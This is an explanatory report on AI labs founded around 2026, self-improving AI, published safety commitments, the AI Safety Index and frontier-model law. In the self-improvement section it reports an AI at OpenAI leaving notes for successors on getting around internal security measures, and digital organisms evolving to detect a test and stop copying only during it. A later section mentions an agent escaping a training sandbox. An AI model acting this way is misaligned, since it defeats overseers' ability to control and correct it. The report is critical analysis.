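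Peng has said that she grew uneasy with the push for AI that works without people. She comes closest in this group to criticizing the direction of a former employer, Anthropic. Keeping people involved could also help them catch mistakes, as with Thinking Machines' interaction models. But models that understand people well enough to be good colleagues will also be better at persuading and manipulating them. The founders would presumably want to strengthen human teams even if autonomous AI were completely safe.

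### Learning without human data

David Silver led the reinforcement learning team at Google DeepMind and was central to AlphaGo. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that he had left, after a sabbatical, to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. According to a later Fortune (2026) article, British company records show that the entrepreneur Geordie Rose set up the company in November 2025, Silver became a director in January, and Rose stepped down as a director in July.

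Silver wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers knowledge and skills from its own experience, with no human data. He describes the mission as making "first contact with superintelligence". In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, he compares human data, which gave AI a shortcut but will run out, to a fossil fuel, and self-taught systems to a renewable one. Most other companies are trying to reach superintelligence by using language models to program and do research, an approach he thinks will fail.

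His evidence comes from games. When AlphaGo played its famous 37th move against Lee, another Go champion, Fan Hui, said, "It's not a human move." AlphaGo had started from human games, but a successor in 2017 learned without any. The rules of Go determine who has won, so nobody has to define success. Most of life has no such rule, so somebody would have to specify a superlearner's goal, as with LeCun's planner.

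Learning without human data also gives up something useful for safety. Language models learn a lot about what people value from human writing, and they often reason in words that a monitor can read. A system that invented its own concepts might do neither. But it would not have read about deception or about how laboratories test AI, and its makers could keep it in a simulation for longer. Which effect matters more is an open question, and a company with this plan needs an answer before its system becomes powerful.

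Silver has promised to give away everything he makes from his shares. Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* (2026) reports that this is the largest pledge ever made through Founders Pledge, a charity that collects such promises, and may amount to billions of dollars. The pledge weakens any suspicion that money motivates him, but it doesn't limit what the company may build, and the other shareholders have made no similar promise. They include the British government's fund for domestic AI (Doolpa, 2026), so national interest plays some part in the funding even though Silver's own reason is scientific.

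### AI that improves itself

Recursive Superintelligence, usually called Recursive, exists to pursue recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds a more capable version of itself, which then builds a better one, and so on. Its chief executive, Richard Socher, was chief scientist at Salesforce and then ran the search company You.com. At the start of 2026, he summarized his reasoning to Axios as "AI is code, and AI can code". If researchers can close that loop correctly, he said in Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026), they could automate the scientific method.

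Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026) reported that the company came out of stealth in May with fewer than 30 employees. Its method imitates evolution, which keeps producing new forms without aiming at any one of them. Researchers call this kind of algorithm open-ended. It keeps an archive of varied discoveries, alters one, tests the result and adds it to the archive if it is interestingly different. A discovery with no use today can lead to a better one later.

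In June the company published its first results. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiment, checks the outcome and picks the next experiment. The system set records on three benchmarks: training a language model on a fixed budget, training a small model quickly, and speeding up the low-level programs that run on graphics chips. In July the company agreed to spend $410 million on Amazon's cloud over several years, more than 60% of what it had raised. Socher said that "as our research loops run autonomously, that advantage will compound", according to Amazon (2026).

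Behnam Neyshabur, who led a team on scientific reasoning at Anthropic, and his colleague Harsh Mehta have since left after barely a year to start Mirendil. *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (Dina, 2026) describes a plan to sell self-improving AI research to everyone. According to The Decoder, the founding team includes people who had worked at xAI and OpenAI. *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* (Dina, 2026) describes a company that is part of the same trend, though it comes from two Stanford professors, Carlos Guestrin and Yejin Choi, rather than from people leaving a large lab. Choi warned at Davos that earlier safety tests may not hold for a model that keeps learning, and her warning applies at least as strongly to one that keeps rebuilding itself.

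#### Why researchers fear it

Owen and Bye (2026) point out in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that many researchers think self-improving AI could be extremely dangerous, and that the large labs agree. One reason is that years of progress might arrive in months, before anyone could test the new systems or write rules for them. Another is that each generation can inherit the faults of the one before.

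Suppose that each time an AI builds its successor, there is a 1% chance of a serious fault that the tests miss and all later generations inherit. After 50 generations, the chance of at least one such fault is about 39%. People would have decades to notice if each generation took a year, but less than a year if each took a week.

A system might also deliberately pass information to later versions. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, Schlak (2026) recounts a Reuters report that an AI inside OpenAI had left notes for future versions on how to get around internal security measures. The report relies on unnamed sources, but a developer of self-improving AI would have to rule out this kind of behavior.

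#### What Recursive says about safety

On its home page, Recursive says that the potential benefits of safely creating such a system "cannot be overstated". It promises, "Throughout, we will prioritize safety," and adds that people should get as much good from the system as possible, at lower risk. In the recruiting section, it says that "it is time to massively scale up safe, open-ended, recursively self-improving AI". It also lists its staff's areas of expertise, which include automated red-teaming, in which one AI looks for another's faults.

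That is all the page has on the subject, and everything except the mention of red-teaming is safety language. The founders don't explain on the page who supervises the loop, which changes the system may make without human approval, or what result would make them stop it.

Co-founder Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, has worked on open-ended algorithms for over a decade. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, an essay on his own site, he writes that he has lost sleep over the dangers and sympathises with people who fear them. He gives three reasons for going ahead. He thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and end scarcity, and that these benefits outweigh the risks. He believes humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so people who care about safety should be among the builders. And he thinks the same algorithms can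 make AI safer.

The last reason is the most original and the easiest to check. Clune cites published methods that he and his colleagues helped develop. One of them, Rainbow Teaming, automatically produces varied prompts designed to make a model misbehave. Another has a model explore its own abilities and report surprising strengths and failures. Developers can then train the faults away. If improved systems also become better at finding faults, safety work could speed up too.

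This depends on being able to tell a real fix from an apparent one. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of anecdotes that Clune co-wrote and cites, shows how hard that can be. In one anecdote, a researcher wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant separately and deleted the fast ones. The organisms, tiny programs with no understanding of what they were doing, evolved to recognise the test and stop copying themselves during it, then carried on as before. Another paper he cites concerns the tension between control and creativity in open-ended AI. This tension is central to Recursive's plan, because developers can promise less about what a system will do when it has more freedom to surprise them.

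Clune's argument from inevitability is much the same as Anthropic's bet and has the same weaknesses. He also skips some of its steps, since he doesn't argue that the labs already working on self-improvement are too careless or weigh the chance that his company will make them hurry. Even if self-improving AI is inevitable, its timing matters because a delay would give alignment researchers more time. Clune told Schlak there was about a 10% chance that it would exist within two years and a 50% chance within five. Someone who shares his fears and accepts those odds has a strong reason not to make it arrive sooner.

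Yoshua Bengio was the lead author of a 2024 article in *Science* that Clune co-wrote and now cites as proof of his concern. Bengio has since urged researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. Both men see the danger, but they disagree about whether a careful person reduces it by building the technology. Clune's essay does explain why and how doing so could reduce the danger, so his case for the company is at least partly based on safety. But his promise to "prioritize safety and alignment", and to scale up those efforts as the technology grows more powerful, contains no commitments that outsiders can check.

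#### Socher's case that defenders will win

Socher is more relaxed about catastrophic risk than his co-founder. In an interview with Thought Economics, he argues that having several superintelligences would bring that risk close to zero. He says attackers used to have the advantage because they needed to succeed only once, but any system has a fixed number of weak points, and AI will make it almost free to test them. Defenders can therefore attack their own systems in every possible way and fix whatever they find. He also argues that if someone could design a supervirus, defenders could design a vaccine against all such viruses, and they would have far more resources.

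This is a serious argument for software, and defenders already use AI in this way. But even a fixed number of possible attacks can be far too large to test. If an attack can combine any five of 1,000 possible steps in order, there are about a million billion attacks, and testing them all at a cent each would cost $10 trillion. Good defenders wouldn't need to test every attack, but if they skipped some, they couldn't be sure they had found the one that matters. Getting a vaccine to people also takes much longer than designing it.

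More seriously, Socher assumes the defenders' superintelligence is on their side. If nobody knows how to align such a system, several of them might turn on people, and they could cooperate. He finds it odd that a machine clever enough to kill everyone would keep making paperclips that nobody wants to buy, but the AI in that thought experiment wants paperclips for their own sake and would not care whether it had customers. He also says a superintelligence would know that it needs people to maintain its servers. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has worked on self-improving AI for more than three decades, told Schlak that he expects robots to learn to build more robots. If they do, the AI will no longer need people for maintenance.

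#### How close it is

Zitong Yang wrote his doctoral thesis at Stanford on self-improving AI and then joined OpenAI. He told Schlak that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve. He also thinks AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results, so self-improvement could stall after one round.

Owen and Bye of the research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement. AI is better at raising a score that someone else has defined, and all three of Recursive's June benchmarks were of that kind. Recursive's records are real progress on one part of the loop, but they don't show that its system can do the part Epoch found hardest.

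Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues against a sudden take-off. Much depends on whether each round of improvement makes the next one easier or harder. If the first round gains 10 points and each later round gains half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds 20. If each later round instead gains 10% more than the one before, the total after 25 rounds is over 980.

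Evidence from the largest labs has moved towards the second possibility. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) reports that the evaluator METR found AI was roughly doubling Anthropic's pace, and that OpenAI gave a model its first "High" rating for self-improvement. It also reports that Paul Christiano, who pioneered training models on human ratings, now considers an AI takeover within a year "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Recursive and Mirendil did not start this race and are much smaller than the companies leading it. They could still matter a lot if they discover a method that the others copy, or sell self-improvement to customers who take fewer precautions than a frontier lab.

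### No new lab over safety in 2026

Several people resigned from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind over safety, but none of them appears to have founded a frontier lab in 2026. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left in the autumn and wrote in The Atlantic that AI labs should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Sutskever used the same comparison when he started SSI, but Robinson used it to call for safeguards at existing labs. Jacob Coxon and Joe Benton, who left Anthropic, have not announced labs either.

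Former insiders have instead started organisations that check other companies' models. In January, Miles Brundage, once a senior policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit based on the premise that AI companies "shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework" (Fortune, 2026). It wants outside auditors to examine frontier models and is developing standards for them.

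Bloomberg's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026) describes the nearest thing to a new safety lab, a nonprofit started by Rishub Jain and other former Google researchers. They object to the growing use of AI to oversee AI, and are building a judge that combines AI and human judgment, for example by having an AI assess another model's work and ask a person when it is unsure. They plan to compare it publicly with AI-only judges and human reviewers to find out where people add the most. The design fails when the AI is confident but wrong, because it will not ask for help, but a public comparison would show how often that happens. Any lab could adopt the method without the nonprofit having to build a frontier model.

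These choices make sense given the cost of entry. An auditor or a better method of oversight can affect several labs at once, costs a tiny fraction of what it takes to compete with them, and does much less to speed up the race. The choices may also reflect disappointment with Anthropic, the best-known attempt to make AI safer by founding a lab. It is too early to be certain that nobody founded a lab for that purpose in 2026, because start-ups often work in secret at first. Ineffable Intelligence existed for about two months before the press reported on it, and a lab founded this autumn could still be unannounced.

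## Published safety commitments compared

Most labs founded since the OpenAI board crisis have put very few safety commitments in writing, which leaves outsiders little to hold them to. Seven kinds of commitment would leave a public record: a frontier safety framework, a signature on the Seoul commitments, a signature on the EU's Code of Practice, a model card that covers dangerous capabilities, testing by outsiders, a whistleblowing policy, and a mission written into the company's legal form.

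On 21 May 2024, the UK government announced that 16 companies had signed the Seoul commitments at a summit there. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks, set limits on the risk they would accept, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within those limits. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the EU code as a voluntary tool, written by independent experts, that companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

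In the table, "none found" means the lab could have made the commitment but there is no public sign that it has. "Not applicable" means the commitment concerns released models and the lab has released none. Softmax has released games and small game-playing agents, but no general model.

| Commitment | Safe Superintelligence | Thinking Machines | Softmax | AMI Labs | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
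| Frontier safety framework | None found (Dec 2026) | Outline only (July 2026) | None found (Dec 2026) | None found (Dec 2026) | Published (Aug 2025), last revised (June 2026) |
| Seoul commitments | None found (Dec 2026) | None found (Dec 2026) | None found (Dec 2026) | None found (Dec 2026) | Signed (May 2024) |
| EU Code of Practice | Not applicable, no model released (Dec 2026) | Not signed (July 2026) | Not applicable, no general model released (Dec 2026) | Not applicable, no model released (Dec 2026) | Safety chapter only (list of Sept 2026) |
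| Model card with dangerous-capability tests | Not applicable, no model released (Dec 2026) | Yes, for Inkling (July 2026) | Not applicable, no general model released (Dec 2026) | Not applicable, no model released (Dec 2026) | Yes, for Grok 4, six weeks late (Aug 2025) |
| Outside testing | Not applicable, no model released (Dec 2026) | Four named organisations (July 2026) | Not applicable, no general model released (Dec 2026) | Not applicable, no model released (Dec 2026) | Some, on hacking (Dec 2025) |
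| Whistleblowing policy | None found (Dec 2026) | None found (Dec 2026) | None found (Dec 2026) | None found (Dec 2026) | None published (June 2026) |
| Binding mission in legal form | None found, ordinary for-profit company (Sept 2024) | Public benefit corporation (2025) | None found (Dec 2026) | None found (Dec 2026) | Given up (by May 2024) |

xAI has made more of these commitments than any other lab in the table, yet it also has the worst public record. One reason is that it has existed longest and released the most. It could sign in Seoul because it was already ten months old, while Safe Superintelligence launched a month after the summit.

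Companies could still join after the summit. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials last added names on 7 February 2025, nearly eight months after Safe Superintelligence launched. Thinking Machines announced itself later that month, and Softmax and AMI Labs came after that. The absence of these three companies means little because officials have stopped updating the list.

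Safe Superintelligence's lack of a published safety framework matters much more than Softmax's, because Safe Superintelligence is trying to build AI smarter than any human, while Softmax trains small agents to play games. A lab can publish its rules for stopping development, protect staff who raise concerns and write a mission into its charter before it has a product. The whistleblowing row is the hardest to check, since companies often share these policies only with employees.

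### What a published framework is worth

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published safety frameworks by December 2025. The list includes xAI but not Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines, Softmax or AMI Labs.

METR looked for nine common elements, such as danger thresholds, protection against theft of a model's weights, and conditions for stopping. The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 had all nine, and xAI's had six. It lacked conditions for halting development, a plan for drawing out a model's full abilities during tests, and a schedule for testing. xAI has since promised to assess each frontier model at least once a year, which partly fills the last gap. But METR had also singled out xAI and one other company for relying heavily on numerical benchmarks, and xAI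 dropped its numbers in June 2026.

A framework can include an element without covering it well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% for stating how much risk it would accept, and many used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development.

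Stelling and colleagues accept that aviation had decades to develop its methods, while AI companies have had about three years. But they also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion, so companies could do much better without inventing anything. The scores measure only what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than it promises.

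The EU's code has stricter written requirements. Its signatories must define "measurable" risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. xAI signed the safety chapter, but its public framework gives no numbers for its own tiers. The omission doesn't prove a breach, because signatories give their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office, and xAI may have included the numbers there. If so, European officials can check them without the public being able to.

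### The AI Safety Index

The most detailed public comparison of AI companies' safety practices is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew about. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the area scores to get each company's overall score, on a scale from 0 (the lowest F) to 4.3 (A+).

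xAI fell from a D to an F, with 0.65. It dropped from fourth place to seventh, ahead of only DeepSeek and Mistral. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+.

| Area | Indicators | xAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | D− | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | F | B− |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | D | B− |
| Existential safety | 4 | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | F | B |
| Information sharing | 10 | D | B+ |

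The panel found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI and "gaping holes" in the company's tests, which had no data on whether Grok can do AI research. It considered xAI's thresholds non-binding because the company had no procedure linking a breach to a release decision and had not said who makes that decision. The F for current harms partly reflects the sexualised images Grok made in the winter. The Future of Life Institute listed recent progress for six of the nine companies, but none for xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral.

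xAI's F was only 0.05 below the institute's 0.7 cutoff for a D−, a difference that one reviewer's opinion of one area could easily account for. The gap between xAI and Anthropic is about two full grades, which is much harder to explain that way.

#### How the institute chose the companies

xAI is the only lab in the first table that the institute graded. To qualify, a company generally had to have deployed one of the most capable models available, or to have done so before and still be investing heavily. The institute judged this partly from a public leaderboard as it stood on 11 April 2026. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, and it kept DeepSeek for one more edition although DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time.

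Thinking Machines released Inkling three months too late to be considered for the index. Safe Superintelligence and AMI Labs can't qualify until they deploy something, however powerful their internal models become. The three labs' absence is therefore not evidence of how careful they are.

#### The limits of grading public documents

The institute acknowledges that companies control most of the evidence, which makes it hard to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that doesn't disclose its practices. A secretive lab would probably get a low grade even if it was careful. The institute also has to assume that official reports are true.

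The institute sent the companies a survey to fill some of the gaps. The five that answered (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai) all ranked above the four that didn't. Companies that care about safety may be more willing to answer, but answering can also raise a grade directly. Meta and Google DeepMind, for example, got some credit for whistleblowing arrangements they described in the survey. xAI answered for earlier editions but not this one, which may explain part of its fall.

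The reviewers also had no fixed weights for the indicators, and their views may have affected the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safeguards. The complaint is partly right, since one indicator measures whether a company stops people from removing safeguards by fine-tuning, which no company can do after publishing a model's weights. Thinking Machines would face the same difficulty. But people who want to misuse an open model will not add safeguards to it, so the lost marks reflect a real risk.

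The institute also stopped collecting evidence for the grade four weeks before xAI's current framework took effect on 30 June, and before Grok 4.7 came out in September.

### What the law requires

Some of these promises are becoming legal duties. Lawmakers pick out the most powerful models by the amount of arithmetic used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as additions.

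| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Other main condition | Model is on the EU market | Revenue above $500 million, for most duties | Revenue above $500 million, for most duties |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
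| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The EU sets two levels of requirements for providers of general-purpose AI. According to a Tech Jacks Solutions briefing for compliance staff, a model usually counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language. Its provider must document the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The provider must also test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

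These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could not demand information, obtain access to models or order recalls until a year later. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that companies that decline to sign the code have the same duties but must show compliance by other means. xAI must do this for transparency and copyright because it signed only the safety chapter.

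AMI Labs is based in Paris, but the world models it wants to build predict encodings and do not generate language or pictures. Even a very capable pure world model might therefore fall outside the European Commission's usual test for general-purpose AI under the EU's rules. The test is only a guide, and officials could still decide that such a model counts.

California's law covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year have the most duties. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. xAI revised its framework to comply with this law, so it evidently accepts that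 it is covered. The law requires xAI to have a reporting channel for staff but not to publish its whistleblowing policy, so "none published" in the table does not necessarily mean that xAI has no policy.

A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, which makes its voluntary promises enforceable. This also gives developers a reason to write vague promises, because a prosecutor can't easily prove that a company broke a rule with no number in it. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. The fine is also small. A company that SpaceX valued at $250 billion would pay $1 million, or 0.0004% of its value.

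New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. Like that law, the act requires large developers to publish their safety protocols, but it gives them less time to report an incident.

### Did Inkling cross the European line?

Thinking Machines has not published a figure for Inkling's training computation in its model card, but outsiders can estimate one. For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic. That makes six operations for each active parameter and each token:

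6 × 41 billion active parameters × 45 trillion tokens ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

By this estimate, training Inkling took about 11% more computation than the EU's threshold and about a ninth of California's. The estimate counts only active parameters because most of the model's 975 billion parameters are not used for any given token. Counting all of them would give 2.6 × 10²⁶, well above California's threshold.

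#### How rough the estimate is

An error of 10% in the training compute estimate could put Inkling on the other side of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission's guidelines accept estimates within 30%, a range of about 0.8 to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Inkling.

Most of what the rule omits would raise the total. It leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text, and it covers only the first stage of training. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka notes that Thinking Machines then used more than 30 million practice attempts in reinforcement learning. If each attempt was 10,000 tokens long, and generating and learning from a token took eight operations per active parameter, this stage would have added about 10²³ FLOP, or 1% of the total. At 100,000 tokens per attempt, it would have added 9%. Neither figure brings Inkling close to California's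 threshold.

Some active parameters, however, belong to lookup tables, which take almost no arithmetic, so counting them all overstates the computation. Developers also have to decide whether to include things such as failed runs, or the computation that went into another company's model when that model supplied training data. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for making such counts, because so many laws and bills now depend on them. Inkling still probably crossed the EU's threshold, but only Thinking Machines has the records to determine whether it did.

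#### How Thinking Machines has responded

Thinking Machines Lab has accepted that EU law applies to Inkling. On the day of the release, it filled in the EU's template for describing training data. Its *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026) gives 15 July 2026 as the date Inkling entered the EU market and names a representative in Europe. The company ticked "No" when asked whether it had signed the Code of Practice.

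The template has no question about systemic risk, and neither the model card nor the company's essay on open weights mentions the subject. A provider whose model crosses the systemic-risk threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. Thinking Machines has not said publicly whether it notified the Commission, and it had no duty to disclose this.

The named representative is weak evidence that the company considers Inkling a systemic risk, since the law excuses providers of free and open-source models from appointing one unless the model poses such a risk. But the company may just have been cautious, or it may have decided that its use policy disqualifies Inkling from the open-source exemption.

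A provider can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computation used to train it. Inkling's test results would give Thinking Machines a reasonable case. The company has done much of the testing the EU would expect for a systemic-risk model, but it still lacks a finished framework.

Training computation is a poor measure of a model's ability. Thinking Machines Lab describes Inkling's successor, Inkling 2 Small, as more capable "across the board" than the first generation, yet it has only 17 billion active parameters. By the same rule, its first stage of training would reach 10²⁵ FLOP only with about 98 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Inkling had. Inkling 2 Small could therefore escape the duties that the law presumes for Inkling. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but only if it becomes aware of the model.

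### A powerful model that nobody releases

Most of these checks begin when a company releases a model. Safe Superintelligence, which has released nothing, could have one of the most powerful models in the world without appearing in the AI Safety Index or having to publish a model card.

The EU's law has the same limitation. It does not cover research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and it largely excludes models that a company uses only internally. Safe Superintelligence would come under the law if it sold access to Europeans, but not if it only used a model in Palo Alto to design the next one.

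California's law goes further because it covers any developer that trains a frontier model, even one that has never released anything. These developers must report critical safety incidents, must not mislead the public about catastrophic risks, and must not punish safety staff who report a serious danger. But only a company with more than $500 million in revenue has to publish a framework or tell the state about the risks of its internal models. The law's fines also apply only to those larger companies. Safe Superintelligence has raised about $8 billion, but investment doesn't count as revenue, and the company has no known product to sell.

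Safe Superintelligence can afford to cross the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that lower speed, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, they cost about $140 million, less than 2% of what the company has raised. Nobody outside the company and its partners knows whether it has already completed a training run of that size.

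There are sensible reasons to regulate released models more strictly. Criminals can't use a chatbot they can't reach, and lawmakers wanted to spare small start-ups the paperwork, though a start-up with billions of dollars can afford it. But a thief can steal an unreleased model, and a model can escape its makers' control or sabotage their work before its release. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 followed an agent's escape from a training sandbox, not a fault in a released product.

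Labs with products also leave part of this gap open. OpenAI was the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute how its outside tests relate to internal use. It said that outside testing finished only "after some period of broad internal use", so its staff were using the model before outsiders had finished checking it for dangers. At a lab that never releases its models, that period of internal use continues indefinitely.

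New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that defined a large developer by its spending on computing power, with a threshold of $100 million. That test would work much better for regulating a rich company with no sales than the revenue test that replaced it, although many of the bill's duties still began at deployment. California could revise its own revenue test, because its Department of Technology must assess by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether the law's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer need to change. The department could recommend counting training spending as well as revenue, which would cover Safe Superintelligence if it trains at that scale and would still exempt almost every small start-up.
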